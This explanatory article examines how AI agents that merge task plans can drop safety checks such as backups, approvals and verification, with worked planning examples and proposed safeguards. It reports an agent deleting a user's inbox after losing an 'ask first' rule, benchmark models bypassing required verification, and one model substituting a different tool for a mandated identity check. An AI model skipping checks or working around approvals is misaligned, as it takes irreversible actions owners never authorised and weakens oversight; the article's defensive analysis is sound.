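# How safety checks get lost when AI agents merge tasks, and how to keep them

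## What a check does in a plan, and how combining tasks can remove it

An AI agent is a computer program in which a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots, uses other software to carry out tasks. Companies use agents to edit code, answer customers and maintain databases, and often give them several tasks at once. When two tasks share steps, an agent can save time and money by merging them, which means combining their plans and doing the shared steps once. Many steps can be merged safely. For example, one login is enough for two jobs on the same database. But merging can also remove steps that only check something, such as testing a backup or asking the data's owner for permission, because they look like repetition and the task can reach its goal without them.

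Few studies examine this loss directly. The basic ideas below come from planning theory, definitions in recent work on agents, and a handful of benchmark cases and incident records. These sources show how a check can go missing, but not how often merging causes this.

### Agents, tool calls and plans

Anthropic's guide *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as LLMs that use tools in a loop on their own. A tool is a function in other software, such as one that searches a staff directory or deletes a record. The model writes out the tool's name and inputs, and the surrounding software executes this tool call and returns the result to the model, which then chooses the next call. *Optimizing Agentic Workflows using Meta-tools* (Abuzakuk, Kermarrec and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an office agent asked to send a copy of Alice's passport to HR. The agent looks up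 Alice's employee record, fetches the document, looks up HR's address and sends the email. The recorded sequence of calls and results is called the trace.

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ways to specify and enforce safe behaviour, defines a plan as the sequence of actions that an agent commits to carrying out. The goal is the state of affairs that the plan should bring about, here a passport copy in HR's inbox. A subgoal is an intermediate state that later steps need, such as having HR's address. Many agents don't write out the whole plan in advance. They choose each call after seeing the result of the last one, so the full sequence exists only afterwards, as a trace. Some actions are irreversible, and the order of actions can matter as much as their content. For example, an agent should authenticate before it opens the data, because doing so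 afterwards is no use.

When a model chooses a tool call, it can only consider what fits in its context window, the limited amount of text it can process at once. This includes the user's instructions, the tool descriptions and the history of earlier calls. Anthropic notes that models recall the window's contents less accurately as it fills. Long-running agents therefore use compaction, which replaces the earlier history with a shorter version, usually a summary. That history may include a standing rule, an instruction such as "ask before deleting" that governs how the agent works throughout the task.

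### Why a check looks like a wasted step

A check is a step that establishes a fact or obtains permission but does not itself advance the task's goal. Planning theory long had trouble with such steps. In *On Distinguishing Epistemic from Pragmatic Action*, Kirsh and Maglio (1994) studied people playing Tetris, a video game in which the player steers falling shapes into place. A player may move a piece to the left and then back again, which leaves the board unchanged but may teach the player something worth more than the time lost. Standard models of planning treated such moves as superfluous because they valued an action only for its physical result. Kirsh and Maglio proposed that a planner's states should describe what the player knows as well as where the pieces are.

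*Formalizing sensing actions* (Son and Baral, 2001) gives a precise example of this using a security door. Pushing the door opens it if it is unlocked but jams it permanently if it is locked. Flipping the lock switches it between locked and unlocked. If an agent doesn't know whether the door is locked, no fixed sequence of pushes and flips is sure to open it. Pushing right away fails if the door is locked, and flipping the lock before pushing fails if the door was unlocked. The plan that always works is to check the lock first, then push if it is unlocked, or flip the lock and push if it is locked.

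They describe the situation as a pair ⟨s, Σ⟩, where s is the actual state of the world and Σ is the set of states that the agent considers possible. An ordinary action changes s and updates every member of Σ in the same way. Checking a fact f has this effect:

⟨s, Σ⟩ → ⟨s, {s′ ∈ Σ : f holds in s′ exactly when f holds in s}⟩

The check leaves the world s unchanged and removes from Σ the possibilities that disagree with the observation. At the door, Σ has two members before the check, locked and unlocked, and one after it. For a planner that tracks only s, the check changes nothing. The timing of a check also matters. In a companion example, a bomb explodes if the agent tries to disarm it while a special lock is in the unlocked position, and the agent can look at the lock only before the bomb explodes.

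Whether a check counts as redundant therefore depends on the definition. *Improving Plan Execution Flexibility using Block-Substitution* (2024) repeats the usual definition in planning, from Fink and Yang (1992), that a group of steps is redundant if the plan remains valid without it. *LAMB* (2026), a paper on LLM agents with long tasks, more strictly counts an action as redundant only if it reveals no new information, makes no relevant change and satisfies no precondition of a later step. It adds that looking again after a change is often necessary. In what follows, a step is redundant if the plan can still reach its stated goal without it. Such a step can still be the only one that would prevent an agent from deleting a customer because of a wrong list. Levesque (1996), in *What Is Planning in the Presence of Sensing?*, had already set a stricter requirement for the plan itself, that the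 robot must know at the outset that the plan leads to the goal. He used this requirement to analyse variants of a plan with redundant or missing sensing steps.

### Four kinds of check

The simplest kind of check is reading to verify a fact, as in the door example, and another is asking a person to confirm. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) combines them in a rule for when an agent may act on a request. Suppose a user asks an agent to cancel "my reservation". If a search that lists every match returns exactly one, the agent has seen enough to act. If it returns two, the user has to decide which one to cancel. The rule also allows the agent to cancel one first and then tell the user that a second reservation matches, provided there is still time to undo the cancellation.

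*Authorization Closure Graph* (2026) describes a confirmation message that states the exact action and its current consequences, such as a charge or a refund. The confirmation permits one execution, so an earlier "yes" does not authorize a later one.

A backup is a protective action. It doesn't establish a fact or obtain permission, so it is better called a safeguard, meaning any check or protective action whose absence makes harm more likely or larger. It belongs in this list because a planner has the same reason to drop it, which is that the deletion succeeds without it. A backup also lets an agent act first and tell the user afterwards, which is no use if nobody can undo the action.

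The last kind of check is inspecting the result, because an action can go wrong without producing an error message. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) reports a benchmark of 640 code edits over 224 files. Edits that located their target by line number corrupted 99.1% of files once the lines had shifted by one, and edits that located it by function name changed the wrong function 12.7% of the time. The paper's remedy is an automatic check before the action takes effect, but these results are also a good reason to look at the file afterwards instead of relying on the absence of an error.

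### Two tasks on one customer database

Suppose a company gives its agent two clean-up jobs. Task A deletes inactive customer accounts, and task B merges duplicate accounts, where one customer has two records.

| Task A: delete inactive accounts | Task B: merge duplicate accounts |
|---|---|
| A1. Back up the accounts | B1. Back up the accounts |
| A2. Test that the backup restores | B2. Test that the backup restores |
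| A3. Get the owner's approval of the list of accounts to delete | B3. Get the owner's approval of the list of accounts to merge |
| A4. Delete the accounts | B4. Merge the accounts |

If the agent describes its subgoals as "backup exists", "backup tested" and "owner has approved", then A1 to A3 appear to satisfy all three for both tasks. The merged plan has five steps (A1, A2, A3, A4, B4) and reaches both goals.

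The backup, however, dates from before the deletion. If the merge goes wrong and the company restores that backup, the deleted accounts come back and every other change since A1 is lost. If A1 copied only the inactive accounts, the active duplicates have no backup, and passing the test in A2 doesn't mean the company can recover the records that B4 rewrites. The owner approved a list of accounts to delete but has never seen the list of pairs to merge, which may include a father and son with the same name and address. The deletion may also have removed one account from a pair. Neither task includes an inspection of the result, so the company might not learn of a wrong merge until an account holder notices it.

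SHERPA, a method for predicting human error in skilled work, classifies the ways a check can fail. According to *Human reliability analysis of bronchoscope-assisted percutaneous dilatational tracheostomy*, someone may omit the check, leave it incomplete, do it at the wrong time, do the wrong check, or do it on the wrong object. For B4, the backup in A1 comes at the wrong time and the approval in A3 concerns the wrong object. Someone who only searches the merged plan for the words "backup" and "approval" will find both and miss these errors. *Predicting dispensing errors in community pharmacies* applied SHERPA to pharmacists, and the most common error it predicted was an omitted check, with 19 errors, or 21.5% of the total. These predictions are about people, so they are useful for comparison but don't show how often agents err.

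The five-step plan could be shorter still. A1 to A3 are as redundant as B1 to B3 if only the stated goals count, so a planner with no other information could reduce the whole job to "delete, merge".

### Five ways a check goes missing

A planner may delete a check as redundant because the goal does not depend on it. The way software records an agent's progress can make this more likely. In one of their benchmarks, Abuzakuk and colleagues store an agent's read actions as a set, so reading a document a second time does not change the recorded state, even if the agent has altered the document in between.

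One check may also end up covering two actions. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) notes that the OpenHands toolkit for building agents executes every pending action once the user confirms. The paper also examines 17 published security advisories in which a product had a lasting effect outside the scope of an approval. In 12 of them, the effect went beyond what the approval named, displayed or recorded. In the other five, the approval remained in force after something it depended on, such as a script, had changed. The paper included only such cases, so these numbers don't measure how common the problem is.

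A third way to lose a check is to combine tool calls into a meta-tool, a single tool that performs a fixed sequence of them. Abuzakuk and colleagues built one called `post_comment` for a web benchmark. It scrolls to the comment box, types the text and presses the button. With separate calls, the model could reread the draft or show it to someone before posting, but the meta-tool doesn't pause for this. They built it to save calls, and in most uses the missing pause won't matter.

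The rule behind a check can drop out of the history. This apparently happened to Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta. *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) reports that an agent lost her instruction to ask first and deleted her inbox.

An agent may also fail to carry out a check that is written in the plan or the manual. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of whether agents know when not to act, records models that bypassed required verification steps, and others that skipped a conversion step and so passed the wrong identifier to the verification tool. The outcome often doesn't show this. In *MANTRA*, Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026) use the example of a manual for buying office hardware, which says which approvals must come before a purchase. They point out that the final state cannot show whether an agent followed the procedure, so they test the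 trace.

The cause matters because each one calls for a different repair.

| How the check goes missing | In the customer-account example | What would prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted as redundant | The planner strikes out B2, since the merge works without it | A mark that makes B2 a protected check, which no merging, shortening or summarising may remove |
| One check serves two actions | The approval in A3 counts for B4 as well | A record of what each check covers and how long it holds |
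| Fused into a composite tool | One tool finds the duplicates and merges them, with no pause to show the owner the list | A break before the merge, or an approval step inside the tool |
| Governing rule lost | "Ask before merging" drops out of a summary, and later plans have no B3 | A copy of the rule outside the history |
| Planned but never carried out | The plan includes B2, but the trace goes from B1 to B3 | A gate: a mechanism outside the model that blocks B4 until the trace contains B2 |

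Fixing one cause can leave another in place. Protecting A3 does not help task B, because A3 was never at risk. A gate that only checks whether the owner has approved something will let B4 through because of A3. Storing the rule safely will not help either if the agent's only tool for merging accounts gives it no point at which to ask.

In all five cases, the check disappears as a side effect of getting the work done. It is a different problem when an agent deliberately disables oversight, by switching off its monitoring or evading an approval that is in its way. Marking a step as one that must not be removed can restrain a planner that drops steps to save time, but it also shows an agent working against its overseers which step to attack. Some cases are close to the boundary between the two problems. In one *AgentAbstain* task, Claude Opus 4.7 was told to confirm a user's identity with a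 particular tool. It noticed the requirement, but looked up the user's account with another tool and treated that as confirmation. This served the purpose of the check but broke the rule about which tool to use.

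## Combining plans and finding redundant steps

A planner can drop a check when it joins two plans or when it later trims the joined plan. Researchers in automated planning defined both operations decades ago, precisely enough that we can apply the definitions by hand to the customer accounts. This work is theoretical, and the one experiment with language models described below is about travel itineraries.

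### States, actions and goals

Classical planning describes the state of the world as a set of facts, such as "a backup exists" or "the owner has approved". Facts outside the set count as false. Nakhost and Müller (2010), in *Action Elimination and Plan Neighborhood Graph Search*, give each action a three lists: the preconditions pre(a), which must hold before the agent can carry it out, the facts add(a) that it makes true, and the facts del(a) that it makes false. Carrying out a in state s leads to the state

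(s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a)

which is s without the deleted facts and with the added ones. The goal G is also a set of facts. A sequence of actions is a valid plan if every action's preconditions hold when its turn comes and the final state contains all of G. Each action has a cost, and the cost of a plan is the sum of the costs of its actions.

### Joining two plans

Planning for several goals at once can take far too long, so some planners plan for each goal separately. Yang (1997) points out in *Plan Merging* that the separate plans may then repeat each other's steps, and that merging them gives a plan that takes less work to carry out. *Case-Based Merging Techniques in OAKPLAN* (2013), a report on a planner that reuses stored solutions, notes that running the plans one after the other instead may be good enough but can be very inefficient when the goals interfere with each other. For the customer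 accounts, running one plan after the other means keeping all eight steps, A1 to A4 and then B1 to B4.

Yang, Nau and Hendler (1992), in *Merging Separately Generated Plans with Restricted Interactions*, worked out when steps can be combined. In their example, John wants bread and milk. He lives one mile from a bakery and one mile from a dairy, and the shops are 1.5 miles apart. If he makes two separate trips, he drives four miles. Replacing "come home" and "drive to the other shop" with one drive between the shops reduces the total to 3.5 miles.

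They call a set of actions A mergeable if a single action M(A) can achieve the useful effects of all of them, leave the plan correct, and cost less:

cost(M(A)) < cost(A)

Whether a step is redundant depends on which of its effects count as useful. John is briefly in his house when he comes home between the shops, and the merged plan drops this stop because neither goal requires it. If he had left the oven on, the stop would have been worth the extra half mile, but the merged plan would still drop it because neither goal involves the oven.

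Whether the backups A1 and B1 can be merged also depends on how someone describes their effects. If the effect of each is "a backup exists", one backup achieves both. If the effect of B1 is "a copy exists of the accounts as they stood just before the merge", A1 doesn't achieve it.

The order of steps can also rule out a merge. Yang and colleagues point out that two actions cannot be merged if another action has to come between them, because the merged action would have to come both before and after it. So if the plan records that A1 must precede the deletion and B1 must follow it, both backups stay. But someone has to record that order. Yang and colleagues assume that the list of possible interactions comes from knowledge of the domain, and note that ordinary action descriptions don't contain enough information to detect all of them. Their method therefore requires knowing beforehand whether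 B1 is the same step as A1.

Merging can also influence which plan an agent chooses for each task. The most efficient plan for one goal may not be part of the most efficient merged plan, since a less efficient one may share more steps with the rest. By that logic, a planner would favor one vague approval request that fits both clean-up jobs over two specific ones.

A later definition is stricter about what the merged plan must preserve. Ihrig and Kambhampati, in *Storing and Indexing Plan Derivations through Explanation-based Analysis of Retrieval Failures*, treat a plan P as a set of constraints: which actions it contains, in what order, and which action supplies which precondition. They write ⟨⟨P⟩⟩ for all the action sequences that satisfy these constraints. A plan P₁ for one goal and a plan P₂ for another are mergeable if some plan P′ solves the whole problem and

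⟨⟨P′⟩⟩ ⊆ ⟨⟨P₁⟩⟩ ∩ ⟨⟨P₂⟩⟩

P′ therefore keeps all the constraints of P₁ and P₂. A check can still go missing, because one step can satisfy constraints from both plans. If each plan only requires a backup at some point before its change, a single backup at the start satisfies both.

One planner stores the solutions to earlier problems and replays several of them to solve a larger one. While replaying them, it skips a stored step if a step already in the new plan can supply the same condition. In a test on 30 problems about moving packages by truck and plane, plans averaged six steps with this rule and seven without it. The planner solved 87% of the problems either way and took slightly longer with the rule.

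A planner can restore a skipped step if relying on the existing step turns out not to work. Ihrig and Kambhampati mention that whether a plane can carry two packages in one trip depends on its capacity. An approval is also limited, because it covers only what the owner has read. But a planner can take this limit into account only if the plan records what the approval covers.

### When a step counts as redundant

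Once a planner has a joined plan, it can look for redundant steps. If removing steps leaves a valid plan, Nakhost and Müller call that plan a reduction of the original.

Fink and Yang, in *A Spectrum of Plan Justifications*, give the example of a plan for making tea: put a tea bag into a cup, boil water in a kettle, and pour the water into the cup. If the water in the kettle is already hot, the boiling step can be removed. If the plan included a step to check whether the water was hot, that step would be redundant too, since the tea gets made without it.

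Fink and Yang distinguish several standards that a plan can meet, from weak to strong.

| Standard | What it requires | What can still slip through |
|---|---|---|
| Backward justified | Every step supplies something that the goal or another justified step uses | Putting a cup of water into the microwave when the water is already hot |
| Well-justified | No single step can go | Filling a cup, emptying it and filling it again: the last two steps can only go together |
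| Greedily justified | No step can go along with the later steps that depend on it | Some groups of steps that can only go together |
| Perfectly justified | No group of steps can go | Nothing |

A perfectly justified plan, meaning one with no redundant steps, does not always have the lowest cost that removing steps could achieve. Balyo, Chrpa and Kilani (2014), in *On Different Strategies for Eliminating Redundant Actions from Plans*, give an example with places arranged in a ring. Suppose there are ten places, and an agent moves from place 1 to its neighbour, place 10, moves back, and then goes the long way round to place 10. Removing everything after the first move leaves a one-move plan, while removing the first two moves leaves a nine-move plan. Neither plan contains a redundant step, but only the one-move plan is a minimal reduction, which is the lowest-cost plan that removing steps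 can produce.

Fink and Yang report that finding a perfectly justified version of a plan is NP-hard, and Nakhost and Müller report the same for finding a minimal reduction, so no known method is guaranteed to be fast on every long plan. The difficulty comes from the number of possible groups of steps. Olz and Bercher (2019) note in *Eliminating Redundant Actions in Partially Ordered Plans* that a program can easily test whether one particular step can be removed from a plan with a fixed order.

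This difficulty doesn't protect checks. If no later step in the plan uses a check's result, the check can be removed on its own, which is the easy case.

### Action Elimination

Nakhost and Müller's Action Elimination is a fast method that finds many redundant steps but not always all of them. It works as follows:

1. Take the first action in the plan and remove it provisionally.
2. Go through the later actions in order, and also remove each one whose preconditions no longer hold.
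3. See whether the remaining actions still achieve the goal.
4. If they do, make the removals permanent. If they don't, put everything back.
5. Do the same with the next remaining action, until every action has had its turn.

For a plan of n actions with at most p preconditions each, this takes time O(n²p), so a plan twice as long takes about four times as long to process. The order of removal can affect the result. If a plan achieves something in two ways, the method may remove either one, but not both.

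Nakhost and Müller's program ARAS improves other planners' plans by combining Action Elimination with a search for shortcuts. It seemed to work best on problems made up of several loosely connected subtasks, much like an agent's merged to-do list.

Balyo and colleagues adapted the method to account for action costs. Their Greedy Action Elimination calculates how much each possible removal would save, makes the one that saves the most, and repeats until nothing more can be removed. This takes longer, O(n³p), but can give a better plan. On the ring with ten places, the original method starts by removing the direct move to place 10. The move back is then impossible, so the method removes it too, leaving the agent with the nine-move route. The greedy version instead removes the move back, which also removes the whole long route. This saves ten moves and leaves only the direct one.

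### The customer accounts under two descriptions

To run Action Elimination on the clean-up job, someone first has to write the eight steps as actions with preconditions and effects. Suppose a backup step adds the fact "backup exists". A test step requires "backup exists" and adds "backup tested", and an approval step adds "approved". A4 adds "inactive accounts deleted" and B4 adds "duplicates merged". These last two facts are the goal. None of the facts holds at the start, and no action deletes any of them.

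What remains open is what A4 and B4 require. Suppose that they require nothing, because the database accepts the commands whether or not anyone has made a backup. Starting from A1, A2, A3, A4, B1, B2, B3, B4, the method goes through these steps:

| Step tried | Later steps that go with it | Are both goals still achieved? | Plan afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | A2, which has no backup to test | Yes | A3, A4, B1, B2, B3, B4 |
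| A3 | None | Yes | A4, B1, B2, B3, B4 |
| A4 | None | No, the inactive accounts remain | No change |
| B1 | B2, which has no backup to test | Yes | A4, B3, B4 |
| B3 | None | Yes | A4, B4 |
| B4 | None | No, the duplicates remain | No change |

Every safeguard is gone, and the result is "delete, merge". The plan is valid and perfectly justified.

(Anyone who programs this should follow Nakhost and Müller's description and not their printed pseudocode. The printed loop moves on by one position even after a removal, so it would skip A3 and B3 here. Both approvals would survive, but only by accident.)

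Now suppose that A4 and B4 each require "backup tested" and "approved". The same method gives a different result:

| Step tried | Later steps that go with it | Are both goals still achieved? | Plan afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | A2, and then A4, which needs a tested backup | No, the inactive accounts remain | No change |
| A2 | A4 | No, the inactive accounts remain | No change |
| A3 | A4, which needs approval | No, the inactive accounts remain | No change |
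| A4 | None | No, the inactive accounts remain | No change |
| B1 | None, because B2 can test the backup from A1 | Yes | A1, A2, A3, A4, B2, B3, B4 |
| B2 | None, because "backup tested" still holds from A2 | Yes | A1, A2, A3, A4, B3, B4 |
| B3 | None, because "approved" still holds from A3 | Yes | A1, A2, A3, A4, B4 |
| B4 | None | No, the duplicates remain | No change |

The general requirements keep the checks for task A but none of the checks for task B. Once A3 has added "approved", that fact holds for the rest of the plan, regardless of what the agent does next or what the owner was looking at. More specific requirements would keep all eight steps, but someone has to write them.

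The order of the steps determines which checks survive. Suppose the agent does all the checking first: A1, A2, A3, B1, B2, B3, A4, B4. When Action Elimination tries removing A1, it also removes A2. B1 and B2 still provide a tested backup before the deletion, so the plan still achieves both goals. It then removes A3, because B3 provides an approval. This leaves B1, B2, B3, A4, B4, and the agent now deletes accounts based on an approval that covered only the pairs to merge.

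The greedy version first removes the steps that save the most time. Suppose a backup takes one hour, a test three, an approval eight because the owner is slow to reply, and the deletion and the merge one each. If A4 and B4 require nothing, the greedy version starts by removing the approvals, B3 and then A3, because each removal saves eight hours. It then removes A1 with A2, and B1 with B2, which leaves the same two-step plan.

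The time a step takes can also change the result. Suppose all the checks come first, A4 and B4 have the general requirements, and the owner needs eight hours for the pairs but only three for the deletion list. The original method drops A3 because it comes first, while the greedy version drops B3 because it takes longer. The greedy version is therefore more likely to drop the approval for a list that needs careful reading than for one the owner can skim.

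### Why a step that only gathers information is redundant

The tests and approvals in the two descriptions above add facts to the state s, but many checks would not. When an agent reads a customer's record to make sure that it has the right person, or looks at the lock on the security door, s stays the same. In the classical model, such a step is therefore redundant in any plan, unless a later action or the goal requires the knowledge.

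Newer versions of these methods have the same problem. In *On Speeding Up Methods for Identifying Redundant Actions in Plans*, Med and Chrpa (2022) save time by looking for action cycles, which are groups of steps that can be removed without affecting the states that follow. A step that only reads something fits this description by itself. They also identify the actions that are not redundant in a given plan, but a check would be among them only if something else in the plan depended on it.

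A check can also become redundant when another part of the plan changes. *Improving Plan Execution Flexibility using Block-Substitution* gives an example in which moving two passengers with one lift takes nine actions. If a second lift carries one of the passengers, that part of the plan gets shorter, and one of the first lift's movements becomes unnecessary. The paper's method removes that movement too, which leaves seven actions. An approval could become redundant in the same way if an agent's usual tool for merging accounts requires an approval number and the agent switches to a faster tool that doesn't.

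### Planners that keep track of knowledge

Some planners represent what the agent knows, and this can lead them to keep a check. Tuan, Baral and Son, in *Regression with respect to sensing actions and partial states*, divide facts into those the agent knows to be true, those it knows to be false, and those it doesn't know. An ordinary action has lists of facts it adds and deletes, while a sensing action has a list of facts it reveals to be true or false.

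In their example, a driver wants to get to Evanston. The route along Western Avenue requires that traffic there is not bad, and the other route requires that it is. The driver doesn't know at the start, so the plan is to check the traffic and then take whichever route fits. The planner keeps the check because both driving actions depend on its result. Without it, neither requirement would be among the known facts, so the driver could take neither route.

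*Replanning in Domains with Partial Information and Sensing Actions* (Brafman and Shani, 2014) describes a way to get the same result from an ordinary planner. For each fact p, the method adds a fact Kp, which means that the agent knows p. Checking p then has an effect like any other action, because it can add Kp, which a later action can require. Action Elimination would then keep a check whenever a later step needed the knowledge and nothing else supplied it.

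The running example is a game in which an agent crosses a grid with monsters that it can't see but can smell from a neighbouring square. The agent must know that a square is safe before entering it, so smelling for monsters is a necessary step.

Planning with every possible state in mind is slow, so Brafman and Shani's planner picks one possible starting state and assumes that each check will turn out as it would in that state. If a check turns out differently, the planner makes a new plan. The plan must still include the checks, because the planner tracks what the agent would and would not know. They note that planning as if the chosen state were the real one would be a much easier problem. It would also make the checks pointless. An agent that assumes from the start that its backup works is, in effect, planning this way.

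These planners keep a check for two reasons. A later action may require the information it provides, as in the traffic example, or the plan might fail without it, as with the security door that jams. Neither reason applies automatically to the checks on the customer accounts. The merge command works whether or not the listed pairs are true duplicates. If the goal is "the listed pairs are merged", the plan without an approval succeeds in every possible state of the world, including one where it wrongly merges a father's account with his son's. Even a planner that perfectly represented what information it lacked would drop the approval step, B3. To keep it, someone has to make the approval a requirement of B4 or specify in the goal that only true duplicates are merged.

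### How language models merge plans

Agents built on language models usually don't have lists of preconditions and effects. They merge plans by writing a new one. In *Decompose, Plan in Parallel, and Merge*, Lu, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested one way of organising this on travel planning, where a trip has to satisfy many conditions at once.

The method first splits a request into four parts: transport, accommodation, attractions and meals. A separate model instance plans each part without seeing the others' work. Each one writes several versions and is instructed to leave enough of the budget for the rest of the trip. Another instance then merges the parts in a fixed order: transport and attractions first, then accommodation, then meals. It tries every combination of the versions and accepts one that passes all the tests.

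The tests come from Lu and colleagues' verification and refinement module, which is ordinary program code that looks for broken rules in a finished plan. If it finds any, the model receives the plan and a list of the problems and tries again, up to ten times. The module runs on the four partial plans as well as the merged one.

The table shows the percentage of plans that satisfied every rule of TravelPlanner, a benchmark for planning trips. "Direct" means the model writes the whole plan at once, and "step by step" means it reasons in writing first. LLM-Modulo is an earlier method that uses the same checking code but doesn't split the task.

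| Model | Direct | Step by step | LLM-Modulo | Split and merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 2.8 | 0.6 | 36.7 | 58.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 6.6 | 6.6 | 39.4 | 64.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 6.7 | 7.8 | 57.8 | 76.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 17.8 | 25.0 | – | 87.2 |

These are older models, and current ones would probably do better, so the comparison between the methods is more informative. Splitting and merging helped even when LLM-Modulo had the same checking code, but the code made a larger difference. Without it, the smallest model's success rate fell from 58.9% to 20.0%. Its merged plans still satisfied 81.9% of the individual common-sense rules, but only a quarter of the plans satisfied all of them. So a merged plan can look mostly right and still break a rule, and in this experiment the model needed outside help to find the error.

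Lu and colleagues adapted the checking code from the benchmark's own scoring code, so during planning the module tested for the same rules that later decided the score. This is a reasonable way to find out whether a model can use good feedback, but it doesn't show what happens to a requirement that isn't among those rules.

The list has 13 rules. Five apply to the whole trip, such as the budget, and eight apply to one part of it, such as the room type or the cuisine. All of them describe the finished itinerary, and none covers how the agent produced it or what the agent must do before booking anything.

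| The module can detect | The module cannot detect |
|---|---|
| A trip that costs more than the budget | Whether anyone approved the spending |
| A hotel that is not in the supplied data | Whether the hotel still has a room |
| A night without accommodation | Whether the traveller confirmed the dates |
| A trip that combines flights with self-driving | Whether the agent looked at the flight times again before paying |

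In this experiment, the items on the right didn't matter because the models received all the information in advance, used no tools and booked nothing. An agent that spends real money would need those items. But a plan has fields for the day, city, transport, meals, attractions and accommodation, and the instructions forbid comments or notes. If a partial plan had included "ask the traveller before paying", the merged plan would have had no obvious place for it.

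Adding a safety rule to the list might not be enough either. If no combination passes every test, the method chooses the one that satisfies the most rules, and each rule counts the same. So it would choose a plan that breaks only the approval rule over one that includes the approval but breaks two rules about restaurants. For the customer accounts, enforcing "the owner approves the pairs before the merge" would require a field in which the plan records the approval, a test that checks this field, and a way to reject any plan that fails the test, however well it does on the others.

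## Deciding whether a repeated check is a real duplicate

With the general requirements, Action Elimination removed B2 from the customer-account plan because "backup tested" was still true after A2. Removing B2 is safe only if it duplicates A2. Two checks are duplicates only if they concern the same object, in the same state, for the same action and under the same authority, and nothing happens between them that could change the result. No published study seems to have tested all these conditions together on merged plans. The evidence for individual conditions comes from research on reusing tool results, from computer security and from hospitals.

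### The duplicate test

To apply the test, take two checks that look alike and go through five conditions:

1. Both checks examine the same object, such as the same backup file or the same list.
2. No step in the plan changes that object between the two checks.
3. Both checks are there for the same action on the same records.
4. Both have the same authority behind them, meaning the same person approves or the same login does the reading.
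5. Nobody outside the plan, such as a customer or another program, could have changed the answer in the meantime.

If all five conditions hold, the later check is a duplicate. If one fails, or if nobody knows whether it holds, the later check should stay unless something else serves the same purpose.

| Condition | A2 and B2: testing the backup | A3 and B3: the owner's approval |
|---|---|---|
| Same object | No. A2 tests the copy from A1, and B2 tests the copy from B1 | No. One list has accounts to delete, the other has pairs to merge |
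| Same state | No. A4 deletes accounts between the two copies | No. A4 may delete one account of a pair |
| Same action | No. A2 is for the deletion, B2 for the merge | No. Permission to delete is not permission to merge |
| Same authority | Yes, if the same login runs both tests | Only if one person owns all the accounts |
| Nothing in between | No. Staff and customers keep changing records | No. A customer may report that two accounts belong to different people |

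One failed condition would have been enough to keep B2 and B3. It helps to apply the conditions to the steps that create something before the steps that examine it. If a planner has already dropped B1 by mistake, B2 can only test the copy from A1, which A2 has already tested, so B2 looks like a duplicate.

Software that stores tool results for reuse faces the same problem. *TwinHash* (Yun, Min and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that reuses a result only if the task scope, the tool and its version, the input, and the version of every resource the call reads all match. In the paper's tests, comparing only the inputs caused no errors on database lookups that always return the same answer to the same question. But for document retrieval, web searches and text generation, between 18% and 100% of repeated calls gave a different result from the earlier one. The same shell command also consistently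 gave different output in another code repository. So the shared wording "back up the accounts" in A1 and B1 is weak evidence that they do the same thing.

TwinHash returned no outdated results in tests with changing files and databases, as long as the system was notified of each change before the next read that depended on it. If a colleague edits customer records by hand and nothing reports the edit, the stored result looks valid when it isn't. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) similarly proposes that a result remains valid if nothing the step read has changed since. That rule is harder to apply to an approval, because the log may show which list the owner received but not what else the owner knew or assumed when approving it.

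### Time of check and time of use

Even a check that nobody has removed can fail if too much time passes before the action. In computer security, this is the gap between time of check and time of use, when a condition can change after a program checks it but before the program acts on it. Lilienthal and Hong (2025) point out in *Mind the Gap* that agents create such gaps between tool calls, because the model has to read one result before it can choose the next call. In 56 of the 66 banking, travel, messaging and office tasks they examined, a later call relied on something the agent had read earlier and that could have changed since. They found these opportunities for failure by reading the tasks, so the count doesn't show how often agents actually fail.

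*Atomicity for Agents* (2026) describes the same problem in agents that use a web browser, where the page can change while the model is still deciding where to click. The paper's remedy is to check for relevant changes immediately before the click.

For the customer accounts, the gap can last hours. Suppose the agent lists the inactive accounts in the morning and the owner takes eight hours to approve the list. A customer on the list may log in at lunchtime, so the agent needs to look up the last login again before A4. The accounts, the action and the login used to read the data are the same for both lookups, but the fifth condition fails, so the second lookup is not a duplicate.

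The check doesn't have to be a separate step. The agent can send the database one command that deletes the accounts on the approved list that still have no recent login. Lilienthal and Hong tested a more general version of this idea, fusing pairs of tool calls into one, and reduced the average gap from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds. Fusing works well for a condition that software can test, such as the date of the last login. It would not suit B3, where the owner needs time to read the list.

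Approvals can also go out of date. *AZOWL AgentOps* (2026) describes a system that ties an approval to the details of the action. In a small laboratory study, the system wrote nothing when the delivery address or the person assigned to a ticket had changed. The system in *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) rejects changed plans and outdated or reused approvals. Either system would prevent A3 from authorizing B4.

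### When two checks miss the same errors

Sometimes a company deliberately has two people or programs check the same thing. Even when all five conditions hold, the later check can still be useful because it may catch something the earlier one missed. It is less useful if both tend to miss the same errors.

Suppose the owner and a colleague both review the list of accounts to merge, and each misses 10% of errors. Out of 1,000 errors, the owner misses 100. If the colleague's misses are independent of the owner's, the colleague misses 10% of those 100, so 10 errors (1%) get past both.

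Now suppose that 30% of each reviewer's misses have a shared cause. For example, the list may show only names and addresses, so neither reviewer can tell a father from a son with the same name. Then 30 of the 1,000 errors get past both reviewers for this reason. Of the other 970, each reviewer misses 70 for reasons of their own. If those misses are independent, both reviewers miss 70 × 70 / 970 ≈ 5 of them. In total, about 35 errors, or 3.5%, get past both reviewers.

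More generally, if each check misses a share m of errors, and a share s of those misses has a common cause, the share that both miss is

sm + ((1 − s)m)² / (1 − sm)

which here is 0.03 + 0.0049 / 0.97 ≈ 0.035. Most of this comes from the shared cause. If both reviewers tried harder and halved the misses that are their own, the total would only fall from 35 to about 31. Adding dates of birth to the list would probably help much more.

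The 30% is an assumption, but measurements on language models suggest it isn't too high. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked models to judge which of two answers was better. The errors of ten judges built on small open-weight models had an average correlation of 0.21, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical errors. The ten judges provided about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. Three leading models from different companies were right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same errors 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent.

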